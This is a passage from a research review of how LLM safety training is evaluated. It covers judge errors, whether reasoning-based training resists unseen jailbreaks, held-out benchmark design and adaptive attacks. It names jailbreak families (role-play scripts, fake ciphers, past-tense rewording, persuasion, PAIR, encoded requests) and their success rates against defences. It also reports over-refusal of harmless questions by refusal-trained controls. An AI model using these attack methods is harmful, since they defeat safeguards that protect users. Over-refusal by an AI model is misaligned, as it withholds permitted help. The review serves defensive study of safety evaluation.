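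STAR-1 and SafeChain both fine-tune on a teacher's answers, the method with the most leakage. However, Li and colleagues studied which of two helpful answers a judge prefers. Whether a response is safe is a narrower question, and leakage was smallest on questions with definite answers. SafeChain's teacher and judge are both Llama models, so its setup is closest to the same-family rows of the table. Preference leakage is therefore a plausible source of small errors in safety scores, but these results don't show how large its effect on those scores is.

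### A judge from another family

The easiest remedy is to rescore the stored responses with another developer's judge, which takes one more pass and no human labels. However, the new judge can be less accurate. In SafeChain's pilot, OpenAI's moderation tool missed 33 unsafe responses and raised 20 false alarms, while Llama Guard missed 29 and raised 3. If the two judges give different estimates of how much training helped, someone still has to find out which is right.

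Judges' mistakes also overlap. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges with an overall accuracy of 51% to 59% were right only 17% to 30% of the time on responses that all the other judges got wrong. If their errors had been independent, their accuracy on those responses would have been about the same as their overall accuracy.

### Two judges with human review

Researchers can also run two judges and have people read the responses where the judges disagree. At the pilot's error rates, if Llama Guard and OpenAI's tool made their mistakes independently, they would disagree on about 69 of the 272 responses, or a quarter. About eight errors would remain, nearly all of them unsafe responses that both judges had marked safe.

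If the judges' mistakes overlapped completely, all 29 of Llama Guard's misses would remain, and no reviewer would see them. So reviewers should also read a random sample of the responses the judges agree on.

Larger panels use more tokens, and the evidence is mixed on how well they match human ratings. Xu and colleagues found that a judge made of several cooperating agents came within 0.34 points of the attack success rate that people measured, compared with 8.33 points for Llama Guard, though the multi-agent judge used 18 times as many tokens. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found no clear relation between human ratings and the average score of several judges. Xu and colleagues' agents examine a response over several rounds, while *A Coin Flip for Safety* averaged separate verdicts on responses selected to be difficult.

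### Correcting for known error rates

When researchers know a judge's error rates, they can correct the reported share. Solving the equation for $r$ at the start of this section for the true share gives

$$u = \frac{r - f}{1 - m - f}$$

The formula dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen used it for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same correction for language-model judges. The denominator is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. As it approaches 0, small errors in $m$ and $f$ produce large errors in the corrected share.

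The cost is human labels, which researchers need in order to estimate $m$ and $f$. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, calculate the resulting uncertainty. With $n$ test responses, $n_u$ labelled unsafe responses and $n_s$ labelled safe ones, the variance of the corrected share is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{n} + u^2\,\dfrac{m(1-m)}{n_u} + (1-u)^2\,\dfrac{f(1-f)}{n_s}}{(1-m-f)^2}$$

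In their example, a judge with error rates of 10% and 30% needs about 200 human labels for a 95% confidence interval less than ten points wide, even with unlimited test responses.

Llama Guard's error rates in SafeChain's pilot allow a rough correction of its scores. Under Llama Guard's labels, the unsafe share of R1-7B's responses to StrongREJECT fell from 63.6% to 46.6% after training. Correcting for a miss rate of 22.7% and a false-alarm rate of 2.1% changes this to a fall from about 82% to 59%. By this estimate, the model was less safe before training than the labels indicated, but it improved by 23 points instead of 17. The estimate is quite uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 71% to 92% for the unsafe share before training.

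This correction assumes that the judge's error rates were the same before and after training, but the loop gives reason to doubt this. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) reports that one judge's quality on biology questions, measured by $1-m-f$, was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Fiedler shows that applying one set of error rates to both models can reverse the comparison, so that the better model appears worse with high confidence. Fiedler did not study models before and after safety training, but the same problem arises whenever training changes how a model writes. Each version then needs its own labels, which roughly doubles the labeling required.

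By the same formula, R1-7B's gain on StrongREJECT would be entirely false only if Llama Guard's miss rate had risen from 23% to about 43%. That seems unlikely, because SafeChain's reasoning resembles what the model already wrote, but a smaller rise could account for part of the gain. STAR-1's largest gains are much harder to explain this way. Three of its models scored 100% on StrongREJECT, so their true safety could be unchanged only if the judge missed every unsafe response.

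Jiang and colleagues' 272 labels are not enough to settle the question for SafeChain. They average about 45 for each of the six models, and none are for the trained students. Detecting a rise from 23% to 43% would take about 80 unsafe responses from R1-7B before training and 80 after. To get them, researchers would need to label roughly 100 to 140 StrongREJECT responses from each version, fewer in total than the pilot's 360.

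## Reasoning against answer-only training on attacks called unseen

The transfer claim is that a model trained to reason about safety should resist unfamiliar jailbreaks better than the same model trained only to refuse. A clean test needs two copies of one model that differ only in whether they were trained to reason, and attacks that are new to both. None of the main studies fully meets these conditions, and in one from January 2026, the answer-only model did better in most of the jailbreak tests.

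### Deliberative alignment at OpenAI

OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in December 2024 as the safety training for its o-series models. The training began with a reasoning model that had been trained to be helpful, without any safety data. This is a strength, because earlier refusal training can't explain the later results. The same reward model, which had access to OpenAI's policies, filtered the fine-tuning examples and scored the model during reinforcement learning.

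OpenAI reports that o1 resisted more of StrongREJECT's jailbreaks than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and refused fewer of XSTest's harmless questions. But these models differ from o1 in far more than safety reasoning, so none of them serves as an answer-only control. The error bars come from resampling the results 1,000 times, so they do not capture variation between training runs.

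In its most direct test of transfer, an ablation, OpenAI trained a model without encoded or multilingual jailbreaks in the safety data. These attacks were held out at the level of attack family, at least relative to that data. The ablation also implies that the usual safety data contained both kinds. The released model may therefore have trained on attacks like the one in OpenAI's published example, where o1 decodes and refuses a request written in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution code.

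The training data are not public, so outsiders cannot check how complete the separation was. For example, other disguised spellings may have stayed in the training set. StrongREJECT had also been public for ten months, so its requests or jailbreak templates could have entered o1's training data.

OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) more narrowly credits the models with strong results against "known jailbreaks". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, adds that people had essentially designed those jailbreaks against models without this training. An outside test, *Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024), found o1 relatively safe but still vulnerable, especially to requests encoded as mathematics. Depending on whether mathematical encoding belongs to the same family as ROT13, o1 may have failed on a family it had trained on, or its training may have failed to transfer to a new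 one.

### Reasoning and refusal on the same requests

*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2025, has a much better control. Wang, Qin and colleagues started from the 8- and 70-billion-parameter base versions of Llama 3.1, which had no instruction or refusal training. Their larger training set had 5,000 harmful requests and 30,000 harmless ones. The control model learned from direct refusals to the harmful requests, while the other model learned from reasoning followed by a refusal. GPT-4o wrote both sets of responses.

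They tested on 100 requests each from HarmBench and Do-Not-Answer, another collection of harmful prompts, using five kinds of jailbreak they call out-of-distribution. The table gives attack success rates as percentages. The model gave its single most likely answer to each prompt, except in the "best of 64" column.

| Test | Items | 8B, refusal | 8B, refusal, best of 64 | 8B, reasoning | 70B, refusal | 70B, reasoning |
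|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 200 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Jailbreak Chat | 200 | 45.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 70.0 | 4.0 |
| Self Cipher | 200 | 58.0 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 94.5 | 0.0 |
| Past tense | 100 | 50.0 | 20.0 | 17.0 | 40.0 | 19.0 |
| Persuasion | 50 | 92.0 | 32.0 | 44.0 | 72.0 | 38.0 |
| PAIR | 50 | 96.0 | – | 68.0 | 94.0 | 58.0 |

Reasoning lowered attack success in every jailbreak test. Across the first four jailbreaks, it lowered success by an average of 45 percentage points for the smaller model and 54 for the larger one. The PAIR results aren't directly comparable with the others, because the attacker had at least 60 prompts per request and needed only one to work. If the prompts were independent, a fall from 96% to 68% per request would mean a fall from about 5% to 2% per prompt.

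The disguises were new to both models' safety training, but the five tests cover fewer than five families of attack. Jailbreak Chat is a set of 50 popular scripts from a website, many of which give the model a character to play. Self Cipher uses role-play and a few harmful examples to convince the model that the conversation is in cipher, although nothing is encoded. The persuasion prompts usually build a fictional scenario, as did most of the successful PAIR attacks. Only the past-tense test clearly works without a role or a story.

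### What repeated sampling shows

Wang, Qin and colleagues also sampled many answers per prompt from the refusal-trained model and used the safest one. If $p_x$ is the chance of a safe answer to prompt $x$, and the answers are independent, the attack success rate becomes

$$\text{ASR}_N = \mathbb{E}_x\big[(1-p_x)^N\big]$$

With 64 samples, the 8-billion-parameter control nearly matched the reasoning model's single answer on Jailbreak Chat and past tense, and did better on persuasion. The researchers conclude that a model given refusal training knows enough to handle these attacks but does not use that knowledge consistently. On this view, safety reasoning makes an existing ability more reliable rather than adding a new one.

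However, the measure is generous, because a model that refuses a prompt only 5% of the time has a 96% chance of refusing at least once in 64 samples. The occasional refusal may also be unrelated to harm, since a model trained on thousands of refusals may sometimes produce one at random. Sampling harmless requests in the same disguises would show how often that happens.

Repeated sampling also helps attackers, who need only one harmful answer. If a model refuses 95% of the time, eight attempts have a 34% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. The best-of-64 figures are therefore evidence about what the model has learned, but they don't measure its safety in use.

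### Which part of the reasoning helps

The full method teaches the model to reason in steps, reflect on its reasoning and give it a safety score, and check that score before answering. The researchers added these parts one at a time, using the smaller training set with 800 harmful requests. The table shows the success rates, in per cent, of attacks on the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Jailbreak Chat | Self Cipher |
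|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | 31.5 | 50.0 |
| Reasoning steps | 30.0 | 2.5 |
| Steps and scored reflection | 11.0 | 2.0 |
| Steps, scored reflection and final check | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Reasoning steps alone nearly eliminated the Self Cipher attack but barely affected Jailbreak Chat. In one example, the model gave its reasoning a safety score of zero and then wrote the harmful answer anyway. Resistance to Jailbreak Chat came mostly from the habit of reviewing the reasoning and refusing when it looked unsafe, which the general label "reasoning" doesn't distinguish from the reasoning steps themselves.

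The control did worse against these scripts when trained on more data. Attack success on Jailbreak Chat rose from 31.5% with the small training set to 45.5% with the large one, and from 55% to 70% for the 70-billion-parameter control. One possible reason is that harmful requests made up 24% of the small set but only 14% of the large one. The reasoning models did not get worse, so the gap between the two kinds of training widened.

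The two kinds of training probably also differed on harmless prompts. On the small set, the 8-billion-parameter control solved 8% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems, while the reasoning model solved 67%. The method teaches the model to reason about every query, so its advantage may come partly from general practice in reasoning.

Another experiment started from the instruction-following version of Llama 3, which already had safety training. Reasoning lowered the success rate of past-tense attacks from 21% to 6%, but the rate for persuasion attacks fell only from 32% to 26%, a difference of three prompts. The circuit-breaker method, which interrupts harmful processing inside the model, cut these rates to 2% and 4%, respectively. Latent adversarial training, which trains a model to withstand disturbances to its internal activity, cut both to 2%. Neither method relies on written reasoning,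 so a model can resist these disguises without it. However, the researchers used already-trained models for both methods, and those models had different training data.

Visible reasoning can also leak harmful material and reveal a model's safety logic to attackers, so Wang, Tang and colleagues, in *More Thinking, Less Talking*, ask whether a model can keep the benefits of reasoning without writing it out. This also matters for the transfer claim, because a reasoning model is trained differently from an answer-only model and uses more computation at test time, since it writes more text before it answers. Testing it with its reasoning switched off would help separate the two effects.

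### AIDSAFE and its control

*Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest gains. In its method, AIDSAFE, two copies of Mixtral 8x22B take turns improving safety reasoning based on five written policies. A third copy then removes reasoning that is repetitive, deceptive or in conflict with the policies. The researchers applied this to 5,000 prompts from BeaverTails and generated another 5,000 examples from general instructions.

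They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a model they call Mixtral, which is actually the much smaller Mistral-7B-Instruct. The answer-only controls learned from the safe answers that came with the original datasets. The table gives safe rates in per cent, except in the last two rows. The XSTest row gives the share of harmless questions that the model did not refuse, and the MMLU row gives results on a test of general knowledge.

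| Test | Mistral: before | Answer-only | Reasoning | Qwen: before | Answer-only | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 76.0 | 79.6 | 96.0 | 94.1 | 88.0 | 97.0 |
| WildChat | 31.0 | 33.5 | 86.0 | 95.5 | 59.4 | 96.5 |
| StrongREJECT jailbreaks | 51.1 | 67.0 | 94.0 | 72.8 | 59.5 | 95.4 |
| XSTest | 98.8 | 87.6 | 91.8 | 99.2 | 98.0 | 93.6 |
| MMLU | 35.4 | 31.4 | 34.5 | 75.8 | 55.7 | 60.5 |

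Kumarage and colleagues call the held-out BeaverTails prompts in-domain and the 200 WildChat prompts out-of-domain. The WildChat prompts are real requests that scored high for harm. They differ from the training prompts in source and style but don't necessarily contain jailbreaks. The third row is the better test of transfer because it combines more than 300 StrongREJECT requests with 12 jailbreak templates, and safety training did not include the templates or any other deliberate jailbreak examples. The paper does not describe any comparison between the BeaverTails and StrongREJECT requests.

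The answer-only control is the weak point of this comparison. It made Qwen less safe on all three harmful sets and lowered its MMLU score by 20 points. If the control differed only in lacking reasoning, it should not have damaged Qwen so much more than it damaged Mistral. The original answers were probably a poor fit for Qwen, which already gave better ones. AIDSAFE's answers came from a much stronger source, so the gap between the two columns combines the effect of the reasoning with that of better answers.

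Kumarage and colleagues compared AIDSAFE's reasoning with reasoning that Mixtral 8x22B wrote in a single pass. Training on the single-pass reasoning produced similar rates of safe responses but more needless refusals. Deliberation between agents therefore seems to help with harmless questions, while the simpler method seems to be enough for the gain in safety. Neither result isolates the effect of the reasoning, because the comparison lacked a control trained on AIDSAFE's own examples with the reasoning deleted.

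### A study in which direct refusals did better

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, compare teaching safety reasoning through detailed rules, like statutes, with teaching it through short principles and worked cases, like legal precedents. They trained on 500 harmful BeaverTails requests paired with the model's own generated reasoning. Their control paired the requests with a standard one-sentence refusal.

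They tested Llama 3 8B Instruct and the reasoning model Deepthought-8B on StrongREJECT requests under PAIR and a persuasion attack that misrepresents the attacker's purpose. GPT-4o had filtered the rule-based training data, and GPT-4o-mini scored the final answers. The table gives attack success rates as percentages.

| Training | Llama: PAIR | Llama: persuasion | Deepthought: PAIR | Deepthought: persuasion |
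|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4 | 19.4 | 84.0 | 48.7 |
| Direct refusal | 37.1 | 9.0 | 51.4 | 6.1 |
| Reasoning over rules | 38.0 | 15.0 | 79.9 | 39.7 |
| Reasoning over cases | 30.5 | 12.2 | 78.6 | 31.1 |
| Cases with reinforcement learning | 20.4 | 8.1 | 76.2 | 23.0 |

Among the three fine-tuned versions, direct refusal had the lowest attack success rate in three of the four tests. For Deepthought, the gap was at least 25 points. Reasoning over rules, the version closest to OpenAI's method, had a higher attack success rate than direct refusal in all four tests.

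Jin and colleagues attribute the control's success to indiscriminate refusal, since the control also became much less helpful on XSTest. This is plausible because all 500 training requests were harmful, so the control could learn to produce the same sentence whatever the prompt. But XSTest contains no jailbreaks, so it can't show how much of the resistance to PAIR came from refusing everything. Testing the control on harmless requests written in the style of PAIR attacks would help measure that.

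The comparison also put training on reasoning at a disadvantage in one respect. The researchers found that some of the case-based training examples contained flawed reasoning that ended in compliance with a harmful request, while the direct refusals contained no such errors.

The study's final method, CADA, addresses this with reinforcement learning. The model loses a point for complying with a harmful request, gets nothing for refusing without reasoning, and gains a point for refusing with reasoning. A penalty keeps it close to its original behaviour. On Llama, CADA beat direct refusal under both attacks and answered 89.1% of XSTest's harmless questions, compared with 88.0% before training. This is the study's best evidence for reasoning because resistance improved without more needless refusals.

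On Deepthought, CADA still trailed direct refusal by about 25 points under PAIR and 17 under persuasion. The paper leaves direct refusal out of the table that presents CADA's results, so readers have to combine two tables to see the gap. CADA changes both the training algorithm and the data, so a fair answer-only control would use the same reinforcement learning but reward any refusal.

Asking a model to reason without training it to do so did not reliably help either. Adding the detailed rules to the prompt raised PAIR's success rate against Llama 3 8B from 44.4% to 78.3%, but lowered it from 84.0% to 55.8% against Deepthought, which had already learned to reason. Without that training, reasoning may give a model more opportunity to justify answering.

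The two studies that used direct refusals as controls therefore disagree. Most persuasion attacks succeeded against the control in Wang, Qin and colleagues' experiment, while more than 90% failed in Jin and colleagues'. The first control was a base model trained on six harmless examples for every harmful one, whereas the second was trained without harmless examples, starting from models that could already follow instructions. These differences probably matter at least as much as reasoning, so "answer-only training" is not the same baseline in every paper.

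### What each study held out

The table below covers the jailbreak test in each study. "New" means the design or a reported check rules out overlap with the study's own safety training. "Shared" means training and test used the same material. "Not stated" includes cases where the training and test material came from different collections but the paper reports no comparison between them. In the teacher column, "new" would mean the teacher had not already learned to handle the test's requests or attacks.

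| Study and test | Request | Category | Template | Attack family | Generator | Teacher | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative alignment: StrongREJECT | Not stated | Shared | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Safety Reasoning with Guidelines: five jailbreaks | Not stated | Not stated | New | New | New | Not stated | Shared |
| AIDSAFE: StrongREJECT | Not stated | Shared | New | New | New | Not stated | New |
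| Precedents: PAIR and persuasion | Not stated | Shared | New | New | New | Not stated | New, but same developer |
| STAR-1: WildJailbreak | Not stated | Shared | Not stated | Not stated | Shared in the pool | Not stated | New |
| SafeChain: WildJailbreak | Not stated | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared | Not stated | Shared |

OpenAI's policies prohibit every category in StrongREJECT, so o1 had almost certainly trained on those kinds of harm. The o1 row in the table describes the released model, not the ablation. STAR-1's researchers filtered their training requests against the test, but the filters could miss a plain request hidden inside a WildJailbreak prompt. In the SafeChain row, "shared" refers to tactics, since SafeChain's disguised prompts probably covered nearly all of WildTeaming's tactics.

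The three studies with new templates, families and generators all test whether a model trained on plain requests can handle disguised ones. None of them establishes that the request inside the disguise was new. That gap would be the easiest to close, because the training and test requests come from public collections and another researcher could compare them without training a model. The teacher column is much harder to fill, because developers have not published all of the teachers' training data.

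No row has a harm category that was missing from training, so these studies provide no direct evidence that safety reasoning transfers to new kinds of harm, whatever they show about disguises.

### When shared overlap cancels out

Overlap does less damage to a comparison than to a single score. If both versions of a model trained on the same request, both may refuse it from memory, and the difference between them may still reflect the reasoning. To see when this works, let a share $q$ of the test overlap with the training data. Let $D_c$ be the reasoning model's lead on clean items, and let $b_R$ and $b_A$ be the extra safe rate that overlap gives the reasoning and answer-only models. The reported lead is

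$$D = D_c + q\,(b_R - b_A)$$

The overlap cancels only if it helps both models equally. It need not, even if they trained on exactly the same requests.

One reason is that safe rates cannot exceed 100%. Suppose that half of a test overlaps. The reasoning model is safe on 95% of the clean items and 100% of the overlapping ones, while the answer-only model is safe on 60% and 95%. The true lead on clean items is 35 points, but the reported lead is

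$$35 + 0.5\,(5 - 35) = 20$$

In this invented case, overlap makes reasoning look less useful than it is.

The opposite happens if reasoning helps a model use what its training has in common with the test. Wang, Qin and colleagues argue that reasoning draws out knowledge from pretraining that direct refusal leaves unused. If they are right, earlier exposure to jailbreaks would not cancel out in the comparison, because the reasoning model would benefit from it more than the control. For example, Llama 3.1's pretraining data could have included public discussion of Jailbreak Chat's scripts.

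Their past-tense test is the least exposed to this problem. The paper that introduced the attack appeared in July 2024, the same month as Llama 3.1, so the pretraining data almost certainly didn't include its examples. Reasoning still lowered attack success from 50% to 17% for the smaller model and from 40% to 19% for the larger one. Those reductions are smaller than on Jailbreak Chat and Self Cipher, but the attacks also differ in other ways, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of pretraining exposure.

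Overlap also fails to cancel when only one version of the model has it. This depends on who wrote the training answers:

| Study | Reasoning version | Answer-only version |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoning with Guidelines | GPT-4o, filtered by Llama Guard 3 | GPT-4o, with no such filter reported |
| AIDSAFE | Mixtral 8x22B | Answers from the original datasets |
| Precedents | The student model itself | One standard refusal |
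| STAR-1 | DeepSeek-R1 | The same answers without the reasoning |
| SafeChain | R1-70B | GPT-3.5 |

If Mixtral 8x22B had already learned StrongREJECT's templates, for example, only the AIDSAFE version could have learned from that knowledge. STAR-1's control comes closest to removing the problem because it keeps the teacher and the answers fixed, but deleting the reasoning also removes most of the policy content and any mention of a deceptive tactic.

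A shared judge behaves differently again. If it has the same miss rate $m$ and false-alarm rate $f$ on both versions, the reported gap in unsafe answers is the true gap multiplied by a constant:

$$r_A - r_R = (1-m-f)\,(u_A - u_R)$$

Here $r$ is the reported unsafe share and $u$ the true one. Equal errors make the gap look smaller, so they can't create an advantage for reasoning. Unequal errors can. With no false alarms, the true shares would be equal if the judge's miss rate on the reasoning model were

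$$m_R = 1 - (1-m_A)\,\frac{r_R}{r_A}$$

On AIDSAFE's jailbreaks, the reported share of unsafe responses from Mistral is 6.0% when it is trained with reasoning and 33.0% when it is trained without. ShieldGemma judged these responses. Eiras and colleagues found that it missed half of the unsafe responses in their original set and 70% when they rewrote the responses as stories. If it also missed half of the unsafe responses from the model trained without reasoning, it would have to miss 91% of those from the reasoning model for the two models to be equally unsafe, which is well above the 70% it missed on stories. A difference in judging could exaggerate AIDSAFE's gain, but it is unlikely to account for all of it.

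Even if overlap with the training data raises both versions' scores equally, the effect cancels out only in the comparison between them. AIDSAFE's 94% safe rate could still be too high for new requests if training covered some of the test requests. And if every test item overlaps with training, the test measures the lead only on familiar material. Researchers can check whether the lead holds on new material by reporting it separately for overlapping and clean items.

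## Tests with new sources, new attacks and adaptive attackers

Comparing training prompts with test prompts finds only the kinds of overlap that someone thinks to check for. Researchers can instead separate the two by design, either by keeping a whole source of prompts out of training or by writing the test prompts after training. They can also let an attacker work on the finished model, so that no list of test prompts exists in advance.

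### Leaving out one dataset at a time

In leave-one-dataset-out testing, researchers train on every dataset except one, test on that one, and repeat until each dataset has had its turn. The method comes from general research on machine learning. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied it to detectors of malicious prompts. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the whole collection, $D_i$ the dataset left out and $f$ the trained detector, the result for that dataset is

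$$\text{LODO}_i = \text{Metric}\big(f_{\mathcal{D}\setminus D_i},\; D_i\big)$$

Fomin used 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, including AdvBench, HarmBench and WildJailbreak. Some contain prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material the model processes, such as an email. Others contain only harmless text. The detectors were simple classifiers that used a language model's internal activity at the end of a prompt to score how malicious the prompt seemed.

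The main measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. A detector built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.996 in standard cross-validation, which splits all the prompts at random, so every dataset appears in both the training and test data. It scored 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. The chance of ranking a pair wrongly rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four language models, the drop in AUC ranged from 0.080 for the largest to 0.165 for the smallest.

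One possible reason is that the detectors partly learned to recognise datasets. A separate classifier correctly identified the source of a prompt 96.6% of the time. Six of the datasets are entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so for those, knowing the source is enough to classify the prompt. But accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on five datasets that mix malicious and harmless prompts. When Fomin removed 14 internal features that seemed specific to particular datasets, the AUC changed by only 0.1 points. Fomin therefore does not claim that these features cause the gap.

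The AUC may also exaggerate the fall. A separately trained detector scored each dataset, and the AUC calculation compares scores across detectors. If one detector generally gives higher scores than another, the AUC drops even if each ranks its own prompts well. Fomin does report that the best cut-off score varied widely between rounds.

Leaving one dataset out of training is not enough if a similar one stays in. Fomin's detectors caught 71.1% of the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench when the two datasets were left out one at a time, but only 44.6% when both were left out together. The two share no exact duplicates, so the benefit came from some looser similarity. That similarity is hard to identify because removing both left no datasets of plain harmful requests in training. For jailbreaks and prompt injections, leaving out the whole category lowered accuracy by no more than a point.

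These results concern detectors, as did the earlier comparison of guard models on public and new prompts. A model trained to reason before it answers might have a smaller gap, since it also draws on any earlier safety training. To find out, researchers would have to retrain the model once for each source. Fomin warns that this could be impractical with heavy fine-tuning, but it would be practical for a dataset the size of STAR-1.

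STAR-1 happens to have 18 sources as well. The experiment would need one training run with all of them and 18 runs that each leave one out, and then the same 19 runs again for an answer-only control. At Wang and colleagues' 45 minutes per run for an 8-billion-parameter model, the 38 runs would take 28.5 hours on eight graphics cards. For each kind of training, the average cost of not having seen the source would be

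$$G = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(S_i^{\text{all}} - S_i^{(-i)}\big)$$

where $K$ is the number of sources, $S_i^{\text{all}}$ is the safe rate on reserved prompts from source $i$ after training on everything, and $S_i^{(-i)}$ is the rate on the same prompts when training left that source out. A claim that reasoning transfers better predicts a higher $S_i^{(-i)}$ for the reasoning model. A smaller $G$ would support it too, unless both of the reasoning model's rates are already close to 100%.

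Designing the groups would take more care than the computing. Researchers would have to remove HarmBench together with the Trojan Detection Challenge, and WildJailbreak together with anything built from the same chats. Many of STAR-1's sources probably supply only a few dozen of its 1,000 examples, so dropping just one of them would change little. The researchers would also need to replace the removed examples to keep the training sets equal in size, and to include harmless prompts in the style of each source. Retraining would not remove what the base model had already learned about a source.

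### Benchmarks that researchers can regenerate

A published benchmark loses value as its prompts spread into training data. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to produce replacements with little human work. It starts from 200 HarmBench requests and runs published attack methods against four small open models, called development models, to create a large pool of disguised prompts. It then keeps the 500 that jailbreak the most development models.

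The way prompts are selected affects both their success rate and how many of the original requests they cover. In the single-turn version, the selected prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on average against ten other models. A random 500 from the same pool succeeded 53.1% of the time, and HarmBench's plain requests 18.4%. But the selected prompts covered only 77.5% of the original requests. Another rule, which picks prompts for each request in turn, covered all of them with an average success rate of 73.3%.

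Zhang and colleagues tested the prompts on 13 models that were not used to build the benchmark. Some were larger or newer versions of the development models, and others came from different developers or had been adapted for medicine or programming. The attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time against every model, including OpenAI's o1, which was trained with deliberative alignment. The success rate was above the development models' average for 10 of the 13, although Llama 2, an unusually cautious model, lowers that average.

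The prompts succeeded only 7.0% of the time against a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers. This model is not among the 13, but it was one of the ten in the main experiment, so the prompts must have succeeded about 90% of the time on average against the other nine.

In this work, "held-out" instead means that the evaluation models had no influence on the benchmark. The benchmark's contents may still have influenced the models, because HarmBench's requests had been public for more than a year, as had some of the attack methods, including the persuasion attack used in several of the studies above. If a model was trained on the output of those methods, a regenerated benchmark tests it on new wording produced by the same methods.

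This matters less for the high attack success rates than it would for low ones. If o1 had been exposed to some of the requests or methods before, the exposure did not protect it. A safe rate of 95% on the same prompts would be harder to interpret, because that exposure could explain it.

Regenerating a benchmark is still a useful check for memorised prompts. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark without any of the original prompts, the ranking of the ten models stayed nearly the same, with only 4 of the 45 pairs of models changing order (a rank correlation of 0.822). A developer could therefore run both an old version and a new one. If one model does much better on the old version while the others score about the same on both, it has probably trained on the old prompts.

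To test transfer, the builders would have to change the source requests and attack methods as well as the prompts made from them. They could use newly written requests and at least one attack method that supplied no training data to the model under test. They would also need harmless requests disguised in the same ways, which Zhang and colleagues left out but suggest for future versions.

### Attackers that adapt to the defence

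Each of these designs fixes the prompts before the test, but a real attacker can look at what failed and try something else. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences with methods adapted to each one, using generous computing resources. Most of the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for most of the defences.

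The four attacks used existing methods. Three were automated and used gradients, reinforcement learning or evolutionary search. Each repeatedly proposed prompts, scored the results and used the scores to choose what to try next. The fourth was a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a subset used to compare the two directly, the evolutionary search succeeded in 69% of cases and the participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so an automated judge's false positives do not explain the high rates.

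None of the twelve defences is reasoning-based safety training. Ten protect against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks, and the two jailbreak defences did no better than the rest. One adds an optimised safety instruction to every prompt, and attacks on it succeeded at least 96% of the time. Attacks on the other, circuit breakers, succeeded 100% of the time. That test used HarmBench requests, as did *Jailbreak Distillation*, whose fixed prompts succeeded against a circuit-breaker model only 7.0% of the time. The two groups may have tested different versions and used different judges, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 93 points.

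A fixed test and an adaptive one measure different quantities. Let $c$ equal 1 when the response of model $M$ fulfils the harmful request $y$, and let $Q$ be the collection of disguises in a fixed test. Then

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{fixed}} = \mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{T\sim Q}\big[c(M(T(y)),\,y)\big], \qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{adaptive}} = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\max_{T\in\mathcal{A}_B(M)} c(M(T(y)),\,y)\Big]$$

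where $\mathcal{A}_B(M)$ is the set of disguises that the attacker tries against this particular model with budget $B$. The first quantity is an average, so it improves if $Q$ happens to contain many disguises from the training data. The second depends on the model's weakest point. An attacker who finds that the model recognises role-play can drop role-play, and familiar disguises then do nothing for the score.

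That makes part of the held-out question moot. If a capable attacker with a large budget fails, it hardly matters which disguises the training data contained. But the attacker changes only the disguise and keeps the same request, so a defence trained on HarmBench and then attacked on HarmBench could still benefit from having seen the requests in training, as the exposure experiments described earlier suggest. It could also benefit if the judge that scores it helped to filter its training data.

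An adaptive test nevertheless says little about transfer. Suppose that one model complies with 1% of new disguises and another with 50%. Safety training has clearly carried over much better in the first. But if an attacker makes 500 independent attempts per request, the success rates are

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99.3\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 0.5^{500} \approx 100\%$$

The test would rate the two models as equally unsafe. That is the right result for someone deciding whether to rely on the defence against a determined attacker, but it hides the difference that matters to someone asking whether reasoning generalises better than plain refusal training.

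Reporting attack success at several budgets, or numbers of allowed attempts, gives more information than a single rate. VentureBeat cites figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. Adaptive attacks in coding environments succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent and every target equally hard, a rate of 4.7% would grow to about 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The actual rates grew more slowly, so some targets probably resisted repeated attempts. A comparison of reasoning-based and answer-only training could also report success at several budgets, using the same attacker and budgets for both models.

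The PAIR tests in the previous section's audit table fall in between, because PAIR responds to the model's answers but nobody adjusted it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues criticise evaluations that run only a general-purpose attack on a small budget. The closest evidence on reasoning models is the earlier comparison of fixed templates with a trained attacker on Phi-4-reasoning, but that model had no added defence.

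### Training attacker and defender in turn

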